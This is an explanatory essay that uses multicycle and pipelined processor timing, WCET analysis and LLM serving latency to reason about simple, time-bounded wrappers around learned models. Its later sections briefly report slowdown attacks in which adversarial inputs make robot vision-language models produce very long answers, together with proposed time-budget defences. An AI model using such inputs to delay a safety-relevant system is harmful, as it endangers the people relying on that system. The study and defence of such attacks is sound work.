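# Multicycle and pipelined processors as a guide to simple, time-bounded wrappers around learned models

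## How multicycle and pipelined processors work, and why the comparison matters for AI

A learned component is a trained model, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or a language model that issues commands to a computer, whose behaviour nobody can fully analyse in advance. Engineers often surround such a component with a wrapper, which is ordinary program logic that checks, limits or replaces the model's outputs. A good wrapper is inspectable, meaning small and explicit enough for a person or a proof tool to establish what it does in every case. It also takes time to build, delays each decision and sometimes blocks harmless outputs, so somebody has to decide how extensive it should be. Processor design may help guide that decision. A multicycle processor finishes one instruction before it starts the next. A pipelined processor overlaps instructions and completes more of them per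 second, but engineers find it harder to work out how long a given piece of code will take. If it is sometimes right to give up speed for hardware that people can analyse, the same trade-off may be right for a wrapper around a learned model. Whether that inference holds depends first on how the processors work, and the actual numbers complicate the trade-off.

### Three ways to run an instruction

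A processor runs a program as a sequence of instructions, each a small operation such as adding two numbers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another place in the program if two numbers are equal. A clock signal times this work. During one clock cycle, the interval between two ticks, electrical signals travel through the circuits, and at the tick that ends the cycle, registers (small, fast storage cells) capture the values that have arrived. The cycle must therefore be long enough for signals to travel the slowest path between registers.

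Harris and Harris, in *Microarchitecture*, the lecture slides for their textbook on digital design, reduce the speed of a processor to one product:

execution time = number of instructions × cycles per instruction × seconds per cycle

Cycles per instruction, or CPI, is an average over the program. The product gives the time for a whole program, not for one instruction, so the comparison needs two more terms. Latency is the time from the start of one instruction, decision or request to its result. Throughput is the number the system completes per unit of time. If a machine handles one at a time, its throughput is one divided by its latency. When work overlaps, this relationship no longer holds, and a designer can improve throughput while making latency worse.

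In a single-cycle processor, every instruction takes exactly one clock cycle. To execute a load, which copies a number from memory into a register, the processor reads the instruction from memory, reads a base address from a register, adds an offset to it in the arithmetic logic unit (ALU), reads the data memory at the resulting address and writes the number to a register. A load takes the longest of any instruction because it uses memory twice, so it determines the cycle length for all of them. An addition doesn't use the data memory but still takes the full cycle. Because each circuit can do only one job per cycle, the design also needs separate memories for instructions and data, and three adders or ALUs.

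A multicycle processor cuts the same trip into steps and gives each step a cycle of its own. Patterson and Hennessy, in *A Multicycle Implementation*, a section of their textbook *Computer Organization and Design*, try to keep the work per cycle roughly equal, with time in each for one memory access, one use of the registers or one ALU operation. Temporary registers carry intermediate values from step to step:

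1. Fetch the instruction, and advance the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction.
2. Read two registers, and compute the address to which the program would jump if the instruction turned out to be a branch. The processor has not yet worked out what the instruction is. It does both jobs anyway, because neither does harm if the result goes unused.
3. Use the ALU to compute a memory address, do the arithmetic or compare two registers. A branch ends here.
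4. Read or write memory, or put an arithmetic result into its register. Stores and arithmetic end here.
5. Put the number that a load has fetched into its register.

A multicycle processor finishes the last step of one instruction before it begins the next. It needs only one memory and one ALU, since each can do different jobs in different cycles.

A pipelined processor keeps the five steps as stages, which Harris and Harris call Fetch, Decode, Execute, Memory and Writeback. It puts registers between the stages so that each can hold a different instruction. While one instruction uses the ALU, the next is in Decode and the one after that is being fetched from memory. Once the pipeline is full, one instruction leaves it every cycle if nothing interrupts the flow. Every instruction passes through all five stages, even if it does nothing in some of them.

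### Stalls and flushes

Overlap causes a problem, called a hazard, when an instruction needs something that an earlier instruction has not yet supplied. The missing item is a value in a data hazard and the choice of the next instruction in a control hazard.

Many data hazards cost no time at all. If an instruction needs the result of the addition just before it, that result already exists at the end of the addition's Execute stage, and extra wiring can forward it straight to the ALU without waiting for it to reach its register. A load gives no such help to its immediate successor, because its number arrives only at the end of the Memory stage, one cycle too late. The processor then inserts a pipeline stall, a delay that makes an instruction wait for a result, a resource or a branch outcome. Here is the example from Harris and Harris, with the stages shortened to their initials and the clock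 cycles numbered across the top:

| Instruction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load a number into register s7 | F | D | E | M | W | | | | |
| AND s7 with t3 | | F | D | D | E | M | W | | |
| OR s6 with s7 | | | F | F | D | E | M | W | |
| Subtract s2 from s7 | | | | | F | D | E | M | W |

In cycle 3 the control logic detects a load in Execute and an AND in Decode that reads the register the load will fill. It holds the AND in Decode and the OR in Fetch for one more cycle and sends an empty slot into Execute. By cycle 5 the value has come back from memory, and the forwarding wires carry it to the ALU. The four instructions take nine cycles instead of eight, and the OR and the subtraction both finish a cycle late, though neither needed the delay. A compiler could remove the stall by moving an unrelated instruction between the load and the AND.

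Branches cause longer delays because this pipeline does not determine whether to jump until the Execute stage. Until then, it keeps fetching the instructions that come next in memory, as if the program will not jump.

| Instruction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to the target if s1 equals s2 | F | D | E | M | W | | | |
| Subtract (next in memory) | | F | D | flushed | | | | |
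| OR (next but one) | | | F | flushed | | | | |
| Add (at the target) | | | | F | D | E | M | W |

The processor compares the two registers in cycle 3 and finds that they are equal. It flushes the subtraction and the OR, clearing them from the pipeline before they change anything, and fetches the addition at the target in cycle 4. A branch therefore uses up three cycles if it jumps and one if it does not.

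### The same program on three processors

Harris and Harris calculate how long a program of 100 billion instructions takes on each design, using the same parts. A memory read takes 200 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second), the ALU takes 120, reading the register file takes 100 and writing to it takes 60. A multiplexer, which selects one of several inputs, takes 30, the instruction decoder 25 and a small logic gate 20. An ordinary register takes 40 ps after a clock tick to output its value, and its input must hold steady for 50 ps before the next tick.

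In the single-cycle processor, the load instruction determines the clock period, which is 40 + 200 + 100 + 120 + 200 + 30 + 60 = 750 ps. At one cycle per instruction, the program takes 75 seconds.

The multicycle processor needs a cycle long enough for one memory read and the circuitry around it, which take 40 + 25 + (2 × 30) + 200 + 50 = 375 ps. Its CPI depends on the mix of instructions. Harris and Harris use the mix from the SPECINT2000 benchmarks, which is 25% loads, 10% stores, 13% branches and 52% arithmetic. Branches take three cycles, stores and arithmetic instructions take four, and loads take five, so the average CPI is (0.13 × 3) + (0.62 × 4) + (0.25 × 5) = 4.12. The program takes 155 seconds.

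Execute is the slowest stage in the pipelined processor, so it sets the cycle time at 40 + (4 × 30) + 120 + 20 + 50 = 350 ps. Harris and Harris assume that 40% of loads are immediately followed by an instruction that needs the loaded value, and that half of all branches cause a flush. Loads then average 1.4 cycles, branches average 2, and all other instructions take 1, for an overall CPI of 1.23. At that CPI and cycle time, the program takes 43 seconds.

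| Design | Clock period | CPI | 100 billion instructions | Latency of one instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-cycle | 750 ps | 1 | 75 s | 750 ps, always |
| Multicycle | 375 ps | 4.12 | 155 s | 1,125 to 1,875 ps, by type |
| Pipelined | 350 ps | 1.23 | 43 s | 1,750 ps, plus 350 ps for each cycle of stall |

The latencies in the last column follow from the clock periods. On the multicycle processor, a branch takes 3 × 375 = 1,125 ps, arithmetic 1,500 ps and a load 1,875 ps. On the pipelined processor, every instruction goes through five stages of 350 ps, which takes 1,750 ps. The pipelined processor therefore has the best throughput but takes more than twice as long as the single-cycle processor to complete any single instruction. Pipelining finishes the whole program sooner without delivering any one result sooner. Similarly, a wrapper that runs a model's outputs through a row of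 checks can handle many requests per second and still make each user wait longer.

The multicycle design performs poorly because every step repeats the overhead of registers, multiplexers and the decoder. This overhead takes 175 ps of each 375 ps cycle, leaving only 200 ps for reading memory. The clock runs exactly twice as fast as the single-cycle clock, so an instruction would have to finish in two cycles to match the single-cycle design. Every instruction takes at least three, so with these parts the multicycle design is slower on all of them.

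A multicycle processor can be faster than a single-cycle one when a few instructions take much longer than the rest. Suppose the designers add a division instruction that takes the ALU 2,000 ps. The single-cycle processor's clock period must increase to 2,430 ps, and the program takes 243 seconds even if it never divides anything. The multicycle processor can spread the division over a dozen or so of its short cycles, so a program with few divisions still takes close to 155 seconds.

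The pipeline's time of 43 seconds assumes that 40% of loads stall the next instruction and 50% of branches jump. If no load caused a stall and no branch caused a flush, the CPI would be 1 and the time 35 seconds. If every load caused a stall and every branch jumped, the CPI would be 1.51 and the time 53 seconds. As a rough outside check, *tiny-riscv*, a hobbyist's write-up of a small processor core that stalls only on loads and on branches that jump, reports an average of 0.8355 instructions per cycle on a set of benchmarks, or a CPI of about 1.20.

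For this mix of instructions, the pipeline takes at most 53 seconds, well under the 75 seconds that the single-cycle processor always takes. An engineer who cared only about the program's maximum running time would pick the pipeline here, though that maximum is far harder to compute for more elaborate processors.

### Why designers built multicycle processors

The single-cycle processor has simpler timing than the multicycle one, since every instruction takes 750 ps whatever its type, and in this example it also runs about twice as fast. Anyone who wanted only constant timing, and had to choose between those two, would have no reason to choose the multicycle design. Comparing the multicycle design only with the pipelined one hides this, because in that comparison the slower processor has the simpler timing.

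Designers adopted multicycle processors for reasons other than predictable timing. Patterson and Hennessy's *A Multicycle Implementation* gives two "major advantages": instructions can take different numbers of cycles, and a single instruction can use the same functional unit more than once. The design saves one memory unit and two adders but adds a few registers and multiplexers, which are small by comparison. The lecture slide *Advantages of a Multicycle Implementation* lists a shorter clock cycle, less hardware and varying cycle counts, and the Edinburgh course *Inf2C Computer Systems* makes the reuse of functional units a design guideline. None of these sources lists predictable timing as an advantage. Timing might be expected to come first in microcontrollers, the small processors inside machines and appliances, but the slide *Embedded Processor (Microcontroller)* puts multicycle execution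 under the heading of low cost, alongside small memories and the absence of a cache. It describes the low performance as acceptable because a million instructions per second is enough when the time scale is a millisecond.

IBM's System/360 family of computers, announced in 1964, shows how much cost could matter. In a history of microprogramming, Smotherman describes how the cheaper models carried out each instruction as a series of small steps stored in a special memory. This let the Model 30, with an internal data path only 8 bits wide, run the same 32-bit instruction set as the larger models. Its minimum rent was about $4,000 a month, against $35,000 for the Model 65, and it was some 175 times slower on a standard index of scientific work. Customers accepted the lower speed to get a computer they could afford that ran the same programs.

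Simple timing was a by-product of the multicycle design. An engineer today may still choose a multicycle core for that reason, but the history does not show that designers chose it by deliberately giving up speed to make processors easier to analyse. An argument about AI wrappers should therefore not cite their choice as a precedent for that trade-off.

### What an absence of stalls guarantees

A multicycle processor has no pipeline stalls, so the time an instruction takes does not depend on its neighbours. An AND takes four cycles whether it follows a load, a branch or another AND. The time for a run of instructions is therefore a sum that can be worked out by hand. The load, AND, OR and subtraction in the stall example take 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 17 cycles, or 6,375 ps, in any order. The pipeline takes nine cycles, or 3,150 ps, for the same instructions. One of those cycles is a stall, which occurs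 only because the instruction right after the load reads s7. If the load came last, the four instructions would take eight cycles.

Other things can still delay an instruction. The worked example assumes that every memory access finishes within 200 ps. Smotherman notes that when memory is slower, the processor can lengthen any step that uses it until the access is complete. A load then waits for its data, and every instruction may wait to be fetched, since instructions also come from memory. If the delay is fixed, designers can still add up an instruction's time on paper, using larger numbers. If they add a cache, a small fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data, a load's time depends on which addresses the program used earlier, so other instructions can again affect it. Some multicycle cores also shift a number only one place per cycle, so the time of a shift varies with the data.

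Handling one request at a time likewise removes the delays that requests cause each other inside a wrapper, but it doesn't limit how long the wrapper waits for the model, a database or a network.

### Whether fewer states make a processor more reliable

People also consider simple processors reliable, reasoning that a design with fewer states has fewer ways to go wrong. A version of this idea is as old as the stored-program computer. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC* (1945), von Neumann proposed that the machine contain as few elements as possible, and that it never perform two operations at once if doing so would significantly increase the number of elements. He expected this to make the machine more reliable.

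His reasons were specific to vacuum tubes. More tubes meant wider tolerances, and wider tolerances meant slower reactions, so he thought simplicity also helped speed. He also considered working one step at a time fast enough. Multiplying two 27-digit binary numbers this way would take 1,000 to 1,500 steps, or at most about 1.5 milliseconds at a microsecond per step, which already threatened to outrun the people supervising the machine. The operations he wanted done one at a time were steps of arithmetic within a calculation, not whole instructions. He added that the best compromise would always depend on the state of tube technology.

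SERV, a present-day core, takes this principle close to its limit by processing data one bit at a time. *tiny-riscv* estimates that SERV's clock can run at 1,355 MHz, compared with 398.5 MHz for the larger core, which supports von Neumann's point that simpler circuits can switch faster. But SERV needs about 38 cycles per instruction, so its throughput is only roughly a ninth of the larger core's.

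A machine with fewer parts breaks down less often. If each tube fails on average once in, say, 100,000 hours, a machine with 10,000 tubes fails about every ten hours and one with 2,000 about every fifty. This calculation applies to parts that burn out, and an engineer can learn very little from it about design mistakes, which are the greater worry with a software wrapper.

*Microprogramming and the Design of the Control Circuits* (Wilkes and Stringer, 1953) comes closer to addressing design mistakes. In Wilkes and Stringer's experience, the easiest sections of a computer to maintain had a simple logical structure, which an engineer could keep in mind while looking for a fault and could test without elaborate equipment. The control section, which directs the others, was usually the most complex. They proposed breaking each instruction into elementary micro-operations and storing the sequences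 in a regular grid of components, so that designers could change the instruction set by changing the grid's contents, without rewiring anything else. They valued regularity, which is different from having few states. They also meant to use the simplicity they gained to offer floating-point arithmetic, which designers had avoided for fear of complicated control circuits.

The state counts of the modern designs fit the slogan poorly. The multicycle control unit of Harris and Harris has eleven states, each with a fixed list of control signals and a rule for choosing the next state. The single-cycle control unit has no states. It is a table that turns the bits of an instruction into control signals, and the pipelined processor reuses it. But pipelining increases the number of situations that can arise between instructions. Each of the five stages can hold one of six types of instruction or be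 empty, which allows up to 7⁵ = 16,807 arrangements, without counting differences in which registers the instructions share. Not all of these can occur, and the logic that handles them fits in about a dozen lines of equations. Still, nobody would check them one at a time, whereas a student can trace every path through the eleven states in an afternoon.

That difference is the best support for the reliability claim, but the support is limited. Neither von Neumann nor Wilkes and Stringer compared the failure rates of simple and complex control units. A small number of states makes a complete check practical, but someone still has to do the check, and a controller that passes will still carry out a mistaken specification. EDSAC 2, the microprogrammed computer that Wilkes's group had in operation in 1958, used 128 of its 1,024 microprogram steps to decode every possible order, according to Smotherman,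 so an undefined order stopped the machine with a report. A wrapper with the same property would have a defined response to any output the model could produce, including those its designers never anticipated.

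## What deterministic, predictable and bounded timing mean

Even a wrapper with a defined response to every possible output is no use if the response arrives too late. To promise that it will arrive in time, an engineer has to know what kind of timing guarantee the system allows, but people use "deterministic", "predictable" and "real-time" more or less interchangeably. Kirner and Puschner observed in *Time-Predictable Computing* that even timing researchers had no common understanding of "time-predictable". Some used it to describe how much a program's running time varies, and others to describe how closely its shortest and longest running times can be calculated. Learned models often have one of these properties without the other.

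### The range of possible times

A program takes different amounts of time on different runs because its inputs differ and the hardware starts in different states. Its shortest possible running time is its best-case execution time (BCET), and its longest is its worst-case execution time (WCET). Usually nobody knows either exactly. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in their survey of the field, *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, that there are too many combinations of input and starting state to try them all. A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. At a million runs per second, testing every one would take more than half a million years.

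Engineers who measure running times therefore see only a sample. The longest time in the sample is usually below the true worst case, so a system can pass every test and still miss a deadline in use. They can instead calculate an upper bound from the program's code and a model of the processor. A bound is safe if no run can exceed it, and tight if it is close to the true worst case. If the true worst case is 8 milliseconds, a bound of 7 is unsafe, 9 is safe and tight, and 800 is safe but too loose to be much use.

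Such a calculation works only for programs that are certain to finish. No general method can determine whether a program will ever stop, so programmers of real-time systems limit how many times each loop can repeat and how deeply a function can call itself.

Jitter and tail latency describe measured times. Jitter is the variation from one run to the next. Tail latency is the latency of the slowest requests, which engineers usually report as a percentile. If the 99th percentile, or P99, is 13 seconds, then 99 requests in 100 finished within 13 seconds, but the other one may have taken 14 seconds or an hour. A percentile is therefore not a bound. It also gives less assurance when a task has many steps. Suppose an agent, a program that lets a language model take a series of actions, calls the model 20 times, and each call independently has a 1% chance of exceeding its P99. The chance that at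 least one call does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Bounds can be added, so if each of the 20 calls takes at most 2 seconds, together they take at most 40 seconds.

A deadline also covers more than execution time. Becker, Metta and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and Precise Estimation and Debugging of the Worst-Case Execution Time*, give the example of a car that must detect a crash and activate its airbags within a fixed time. A WCET bound for the detection program excludes time the program spends waiting or interrupted by other programs. Engineers add those delays in a separate calculation to bound the reaction time, which must be shorter than the deadline.

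### Five properties that people confuse

Deterministic timing means that the same inputs and starting state, including any hardware state that affects speed, such as the contents of a cache, always produce the same execution time. An engineer can therefore replay a run and get the same time, but can't tell from determinism alone how long an untried run will take. Berg, Engblom and Wilhelm, in *Requirements for and Design of a Processor with Predictable Timing*, describe a processor that read a fixed field in each instruction as a register number to check whether the instruction had to wait for an earlier result. It did this even when the field held a constant, so certain constants could cause a stall. This behaviour was deterministic, but the manual did not mention it, so nobody relying on the manual could have predicted the delay.

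Repeatable timing is a stronger property: the same inputs take the same time whatever the machine did beforehand. A processor with a cache usually lacks it, because a second run can use cached data that the first run had to fetch from memory. Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues (2025) note in *Worst-case performance for real-time systems* that one remedy is to start each run from the same internal state, for instance by clearing the cache. Different inputs may still take different times. For example, sorting a thousand names takes longer than sorting ten.

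Timing is predictable if someone can compute safe and tight bounds before the program runs. This depends on the available methods of analysis as well as on the machine. Kirner and Puschner accept that a system can therefore become more predictable without changing, because someone has devised a more efficient way to analyse it. Early timing analysis bounded two consecutive pieces of code by adding their separate bounds, which still works for a multicycle processor without a cache. According to Wilhelm and colleagues, this no longer gives precise results on processors with caches and pipelines, where the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude. On some processors, the sum of the instructions' worst-case times is not even a safe bound, because of timing anomalies, in which a local speed-up makes the whole run slower.

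Latency is bounded if it never exceeds a fixed maximum, however much it varies below that. The bound can come from outside the program. For example, a hardware timer can interrupt a program after 50 milliseconds and send a default response. This bounds the latency of any program, including one that nobody has analysed. The timer guarantees that a response arrives on time, but the program may not have finished its work.

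Inspectability concerns what a component does, not how long it takes. People confuse it with the timing properties because small, simple machines, such as the multicycle processor's eleven-state control unit, often have all five properties. Other machines can have some of these properties without the others.

### Measuring predictability with a ratio

Grund, Reineke and Wilhelm (2011), in *A Template for Predictability Definitions with Supporting Evidence*, proposed measuring how predictable a program's timing is by dividing its shortest possible time by its longest. Let T(q, i) be the time the program takes from hardware state q with input i. The measure is the smallest ratio between any two of its possible times:

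predictability = minimum of T(q₁, i₁) / T(q₂, i₂) = BCET / WCET

A program that always takes the same time scores 1. The more its times spread out, the closer its score is to 0. Suppose a program can receive a short or a long input, and the cache can be warm (already holding the data the program needs) or cold. The possible times, in microseconds, are:

| | Warm cache | Cold cache |
|---|---|---|
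| Short input | 40 | 50 |
| Long input | 60 | 100 |

The score is 40/100 = 0.4. The definition also lets an engineer score the two causes of variation separately. With the input fixed, the ratio of the shorter time to the longer is 40/50 = 0.8 for the short input and 60/100 = 0.6 for the long one, so the score for hardware state is the smaller ratio, 0.6. With the cache state fixed, the ratios are 40/60 = 0.67 and 50/100 = 0.5, so the score for inputs is 0.5. Here the inputs cause slightly more variation than the cache.

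Schoeberl and colleagues object that engineers rarely know the true shortest and longest times, so they cannot calculate the ratio in practice. They also point out that a measure of predictability can ignore speed. They compare four imaginary processors running the same program:

- Processor A has the shortest average time, but it is so complex that analysts can only give a high bound for it.
- Processor B is slower than A on average and in the true worst case. Its bound is lower, though, so B is the better choice for anyone who has to guarantee a deadline.
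- Processor C has a lower worst case and a lower bound than either A or B.
- Processor D is very simple and has no cache. Its bound is the closest to its true worst case, but both figures are the highest of the four.

Schoeberl and colleagues use D to criticise measures that compare the bound with the true worst case, because D would rank first on them. The same criticism applies to the ratio of shortest to longest time, as Harris and Harris's processors show. On their example program, the single-cycle processor always takes 75 seconds and the multicycle processor always takes 155, so both have a ratio of 1. The pipelined processor takes between 35 and 53 seconds, so its ratio is only 0.66, even though it always finishes first.

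A designer can achieve a perfect ratio by making every run take as long as the slowest. Single-path code does something close to this. The compiler rewrites the program so that it follows the same path whatever the input, and every loop repeats the maximum number of times. On a suitable processor, one measurement then gives the time for all inputs. When Schoeberl and colleagues tried it, the constant times exceeded the calculated bounds for the ordinary code in all but two of the programs they compared.

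They propose to judge systems by worst-case performance instead, which they define as the geometric mean of the WCET bounds for a standard set of programs. (The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, which stops one very long program from dominating the result.) The score covers the processor, the compiler and the analysis tool together. In a trial on Patmos, a processor designed for easy analysis, their tool produced bounds for 16 programs, some of them very loose. A route-finding algorithm and a video program ran in only about 0.003 and 0.004 of their bounds, and other inputs never more than doubled those times. For the route-finding program, the analysis had to allow for a full queue of 1,000 entries, although the queue rarely came close to that size. The way a programmer writes a loop can therefore affect a bound as much as the choice of processor does, and the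 same is true of a wrapper's code.

For a deadline, worst-case performance is the better measure. Kirner and Puschner reach a similar position. They treat predictability as the product of two factors, how little the time varies and how accurately and easily analysts can calculate it, and they give the variation no weight when only the longest time matters. The ratio is still informative where steady timing is itself useful, such as when one device expects data from another at even intervals. Berg and colleagues cite a survey in which 70% of industrial users wanted to know the shortest time as well as the longest.

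Another advantage of bounds is that the bounds of a system's parts can be added to give a bound for the whole. If a wrapper needs at most 5 milliseconds and stops waiting for the model after 400, the two together need at most 405. No comparable rule exists for predictability scores. Schoeberl and colleagues report that Axer, Ernst and colleagues (2014), in *Building Timing Predictable Embedded Systems*, defined scores between 0 and 1 for components such as caches but found no way to combine them into a score for the whole system.

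### Cases that separate the properties

The table applies the definitions to three cases in which the properties do not occur together.

| | Deterministic | Repeatable | Predictable | Bounded | Inspectable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache of the ColdFire 5307 | Yes | No | Safe bounds, but loose ones | Yes | Yes |
| Random delay with a hard cap | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Very large lookup table | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

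The ColdFire 5307 was a Motorola processor with an 8-kilobyte cache. The cache had 128 sets, each with room for four blocks of data, called lines. When the processor had to overwrite a line, a counter shared by all the sets determined which of the four it replaced. The counter advanced by one at every replacement. Anyone who knew the initial contents of the cache and the counter could work out all their later states.

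An analyst who wants a bound has to consider all possible runs at once, and often cannot tell whether a particular memory access will find its data in the cache. The counter may advance if the data is missing but not if it is there, so after one such access the counter has two possible values, and by the fourth it could have any value. Nothing that happens later restores the information. From then on, any new line might overwrite any of the four places in its set, so only the last line to arrive is certain to be there. Berg and colleagues conclude that the analysis can rely on only a quarter of the cache, or 2 of its 8 kilobytes.

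Always overwriting the least recently used line would have avoided this. Under that rule, the analyst knows after each access that the line just accessed is the most recently used in its set, and can reconstruct the cache's contents after a few accesses. Berg and colleagues call this recoverability and make it one of their principles for designing predictable processors. Both replacement rules are deterministic and simple to state, yet the ColdFire's makes timing very hard to analyse. Analysis is still possible, and in a doctoral dissertation Thesing (2004) modelled the processor and derived safe bounds for programs running on it. But the difficulty shows that a simple wrapper is not necessarily easy to time.

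In the opposite case, a circuit holds each message for a random time between 0 and 5 milliseconds. Two identical runs take different times, and the ratio of the shortest time to the longest is close to zero. But it is easy to see that every message will leave within 5 milliseconds, so the randomness does no harm if the deadline is 10 milliseconds.

A lookup-table controller might measure four quantities, round each to one of 100 levels and read the corresponding action from memory. The table would have 100⁴, or 100 million, entries. If memory access takes a fixed time, the controller always responds equally fast. A person reading one entry per second would need over three years to read the table, and would still have no way to judge whether a given entry was right. A program could check every entry against an explicit rule, such as never accelerating towards an obstacle less than ten metres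 away, but somebody would have to think of the rule first, and the check would establish only whether the table follows that rule.

### Where the delays in learned models come from

A fixed feed-forward network, the simplest kind of neural network, resembles the lookup table. Numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by stored weights and adds up the results. A network with ten inputs, two inner layers of 64 units and two outputs performs (10 × 64) + (64 × 64) + (64 × 2) = 4,864 multiplications for every input. On a multicycle processor with no cache and a fixed-time multiplier, an engineer could calculate the running time by adding up the instruction times, as for any other sequence of instructions without branches. Caches and shared accelerator chips can make the running time vary, even though the amount of arithmetic does not change.

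So a component whose behaviour nobody can fully analyse may have the most predictable timing in the system. This complicates the comparison with processors. A pipelined processor computes the same results as a multicycle one, and the difficulty is working out when they will be ready. Engineers may have little idea what a small neural network will output, even if they know exactly how long it will take.

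With a language model, both are uncertain. The model generates text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token requires another pass through the network. Generation stops when the model produces a special end marker or reaches a length limit. The latency of an answer is roughly:

latency = wait in the queue + time to process the prompt + (tokens generated × time per token)

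Response time can vary greatly with the number of tokens in the answer. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) tested models that interpret camera images for robots. In one example, an answer of 115 tokens took 8.2 seconds and an answer of 714 tokens took 47.7 seconds. Both took about 0.07 seconds per token, so almost all of the difference came from the length.

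The time per token also depends on other users. A server generates tokens for several requests together, in a batch, because this uses its graphics processors (GPUs) much more efficiently. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured 845 tokens per second with ten requests in the batch and 931 with eleven. Each request received about 84.5 tokens per second in both cases, so the eleventh did not slow the others. As traffic increases further, however, requests delay each other. In a test with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and prompts from real conversations, the median latency was 2.15 seconds when 12 requests arrived per second and 2.84 seconds when 18 did. The P99 rose from 13.2 to 17.4 seconds, so even at the lower load the slowest 1% of requests took at least six times as long as the median.

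An operator can limit the number of tokens, but on a shared server this does not limit the wait in the queue or the time per token. A timeout limits the total time. Both methods work by cutting the answer short. In a real-time program, by contrast, a programmer who knows that a list never has more than 1,000 entries can limit a loop to 1,000 repetitions without losing anything. Nobody knows in advance how many tokens a good answer will need. A truncated summary may still be useful, but half a command to a robot arm is not, and a model that writes out its reasoning first may hit the limit before it answers.

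### Getting the same output is different from getting it in the same time

People who call a language model deterministic usually mean that the same prompt always produces the same text. Many models don't do this even when the operator turns off random choice and the model always picks the token with the highest score. This happens because computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. To three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each small addition is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. GPU programs add numbers in different orders for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server.

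These differences are tiny and seldom change which token scores highest. When they do, the rest of the answer usually changes too, because the model generates each new token from the ones before it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

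An operator could prevent this by processing one request at a time, much as a multicycle processor handles instructions, but would lose most of the server's throughput. The operator could also rewrite the GPU programs so that they always add numbers in the same order. SGLang, a widely used system for running language models, offers this as its deterministic mode, but it slows every request in a batch, even if only one needs a reproducible answer. In a batch of eleven requests with one such request, total throughput dropped from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

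LLM-42 is a modification of SGLang that limits most of the cost to the requests that need reproducible output. Users mark those requests, and the system handles them as follows:

1. It processes the prompt without mixing it with other requests, so the first token is always the same.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens at full speed, in a batch with whatever else is running.
3. It runs these tokens through the same model again in a single verification pass of fixed size. GPU programs add in the same order whenever the size of the job is the same, so this pass gives the same result every time.
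4. It compares the two versions, keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, adds the next token from the verification pass and discards the rest. It then continues from that point.

Suppose the fast step produces "the red car" and the verification pass gives "blue" after "the". The system keeps "the", adds "blue" and throws away "red car". It sends text to the user only after verification, and it replaces the model's stored intermediate results with those from the verification pass, so that small rounding differences cannot affect later tokens. Every verification pass yields at least one new token, so an answer of 500 tokens needs at most 500 passes even if the fast step is wrong every time, and far fewer in practice.

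Passes with more tokens are more efficient per token, but a mismatch wastes more work. The system had to recompute 6.8% of its tokens with 32 tokens per pass and 46% with 256. Gond and colleagues therefore combine short stretches from several requests into one large pass.

LLM-42 makes the text deterministic for a given set of sampling settings, but not the time taken to generate it. How often the system discards tokens depends on the other requests in the batch, so the same prompt can produce identical text in 2 seconds one time and 3 seconds the next. In the current prototype, each verification pass also briefly halts every request on the server, including those that do not need verification.

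The effect on latency depends on the share of requests that users mark as deterministic. The table gives the time to first token in milliseconds. P90 is the time within which 90% of requests received their first token.

| System and share of deterministic requests | Median, 12 requests/s | P90, 12 requests/s | Median, 18 requests/s | P90, 18 requests/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGLang, none | 27.0 | 50.3 | 29.8 | 65.2 |
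| LLM-42, 2% | 27.4 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 65.9 |
| LLM-42, 10% | 27.9 | 54.0 | 32.2 | 70.2 |
| LLM-42, 20% | 29.3 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 79.3 |
| LLM-42, 50% | 38.5 | 68.1 | 50.7 | 90.5 |
| LLM-42, 100% | 45.4 | 73.9 | 57.1 | 101.2 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, all | 53.4 | 107.8 | 76.2 | 171.6 |

The delay is barely noticeable up to a share of about 10%. Latency for complete answers follows a similar pattern, with one exception. When 2% of requests had to be deterministic, at a load of 12 requests per second, LLM-42's median latency was 2.21 seconds, against 2.15 for ordinary SGLang and 4.64 for SGLang's deterministic mode. The exception was when all requests at that load had to be deterministic. LLM-42 then had the highest P99 of the three, at 34 to 35 seconds with its best settings, compared with 28 for SGLang's deterministic mode and 13.2 for the ordinary one. At 18 requests per second, LLM-42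 was clearly faster than the deterministic mode, whose P99 had risen to 71.1 seconds. All these measurements come from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Gond and colleagues checked that LLM-42 gives reproducible text on several other models, but did not report its speed on them.

Reproducible text lets people who build wrappers replay a failure exactly, or change the wrapper and test it against the same model outputs. But the verification pass uses the same model as the fast step, so it confirms only that the answer is reproducible and doesn't filter out harmful answers. Reproducibility also doesn't help anyone predict the answer to a prompt that nobody has tried. It doesn't help meet deadlines either, and the extra work makes the average wait longer.

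### Time budgets with a default action

A robot that relies on a language model needs protection against answers far longer than its designers would expect from ordinary use. Han and colleagues found inputs that slowed all three models they tested, in the worst case by a factor of nearly seven in their main comparison. A sensible decision can still come too late to be useful. Average latency in normal operation is a poor measure of this risk, since an adversary can choose the inputs that take longest.

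As a countermeasure, Han and colleagues suggest giving the model explicit time and token budgets. When an answer approaches its budget, the system would switch to a fallback with a known maximum duration. It might end the answer early and use a structured partial result, or turn to a smaller model that produces only the decision the robot needs. They also suggest monitoring the start of an answer for signs that it will be long, so the system can switch sooner. They do not test these measures.

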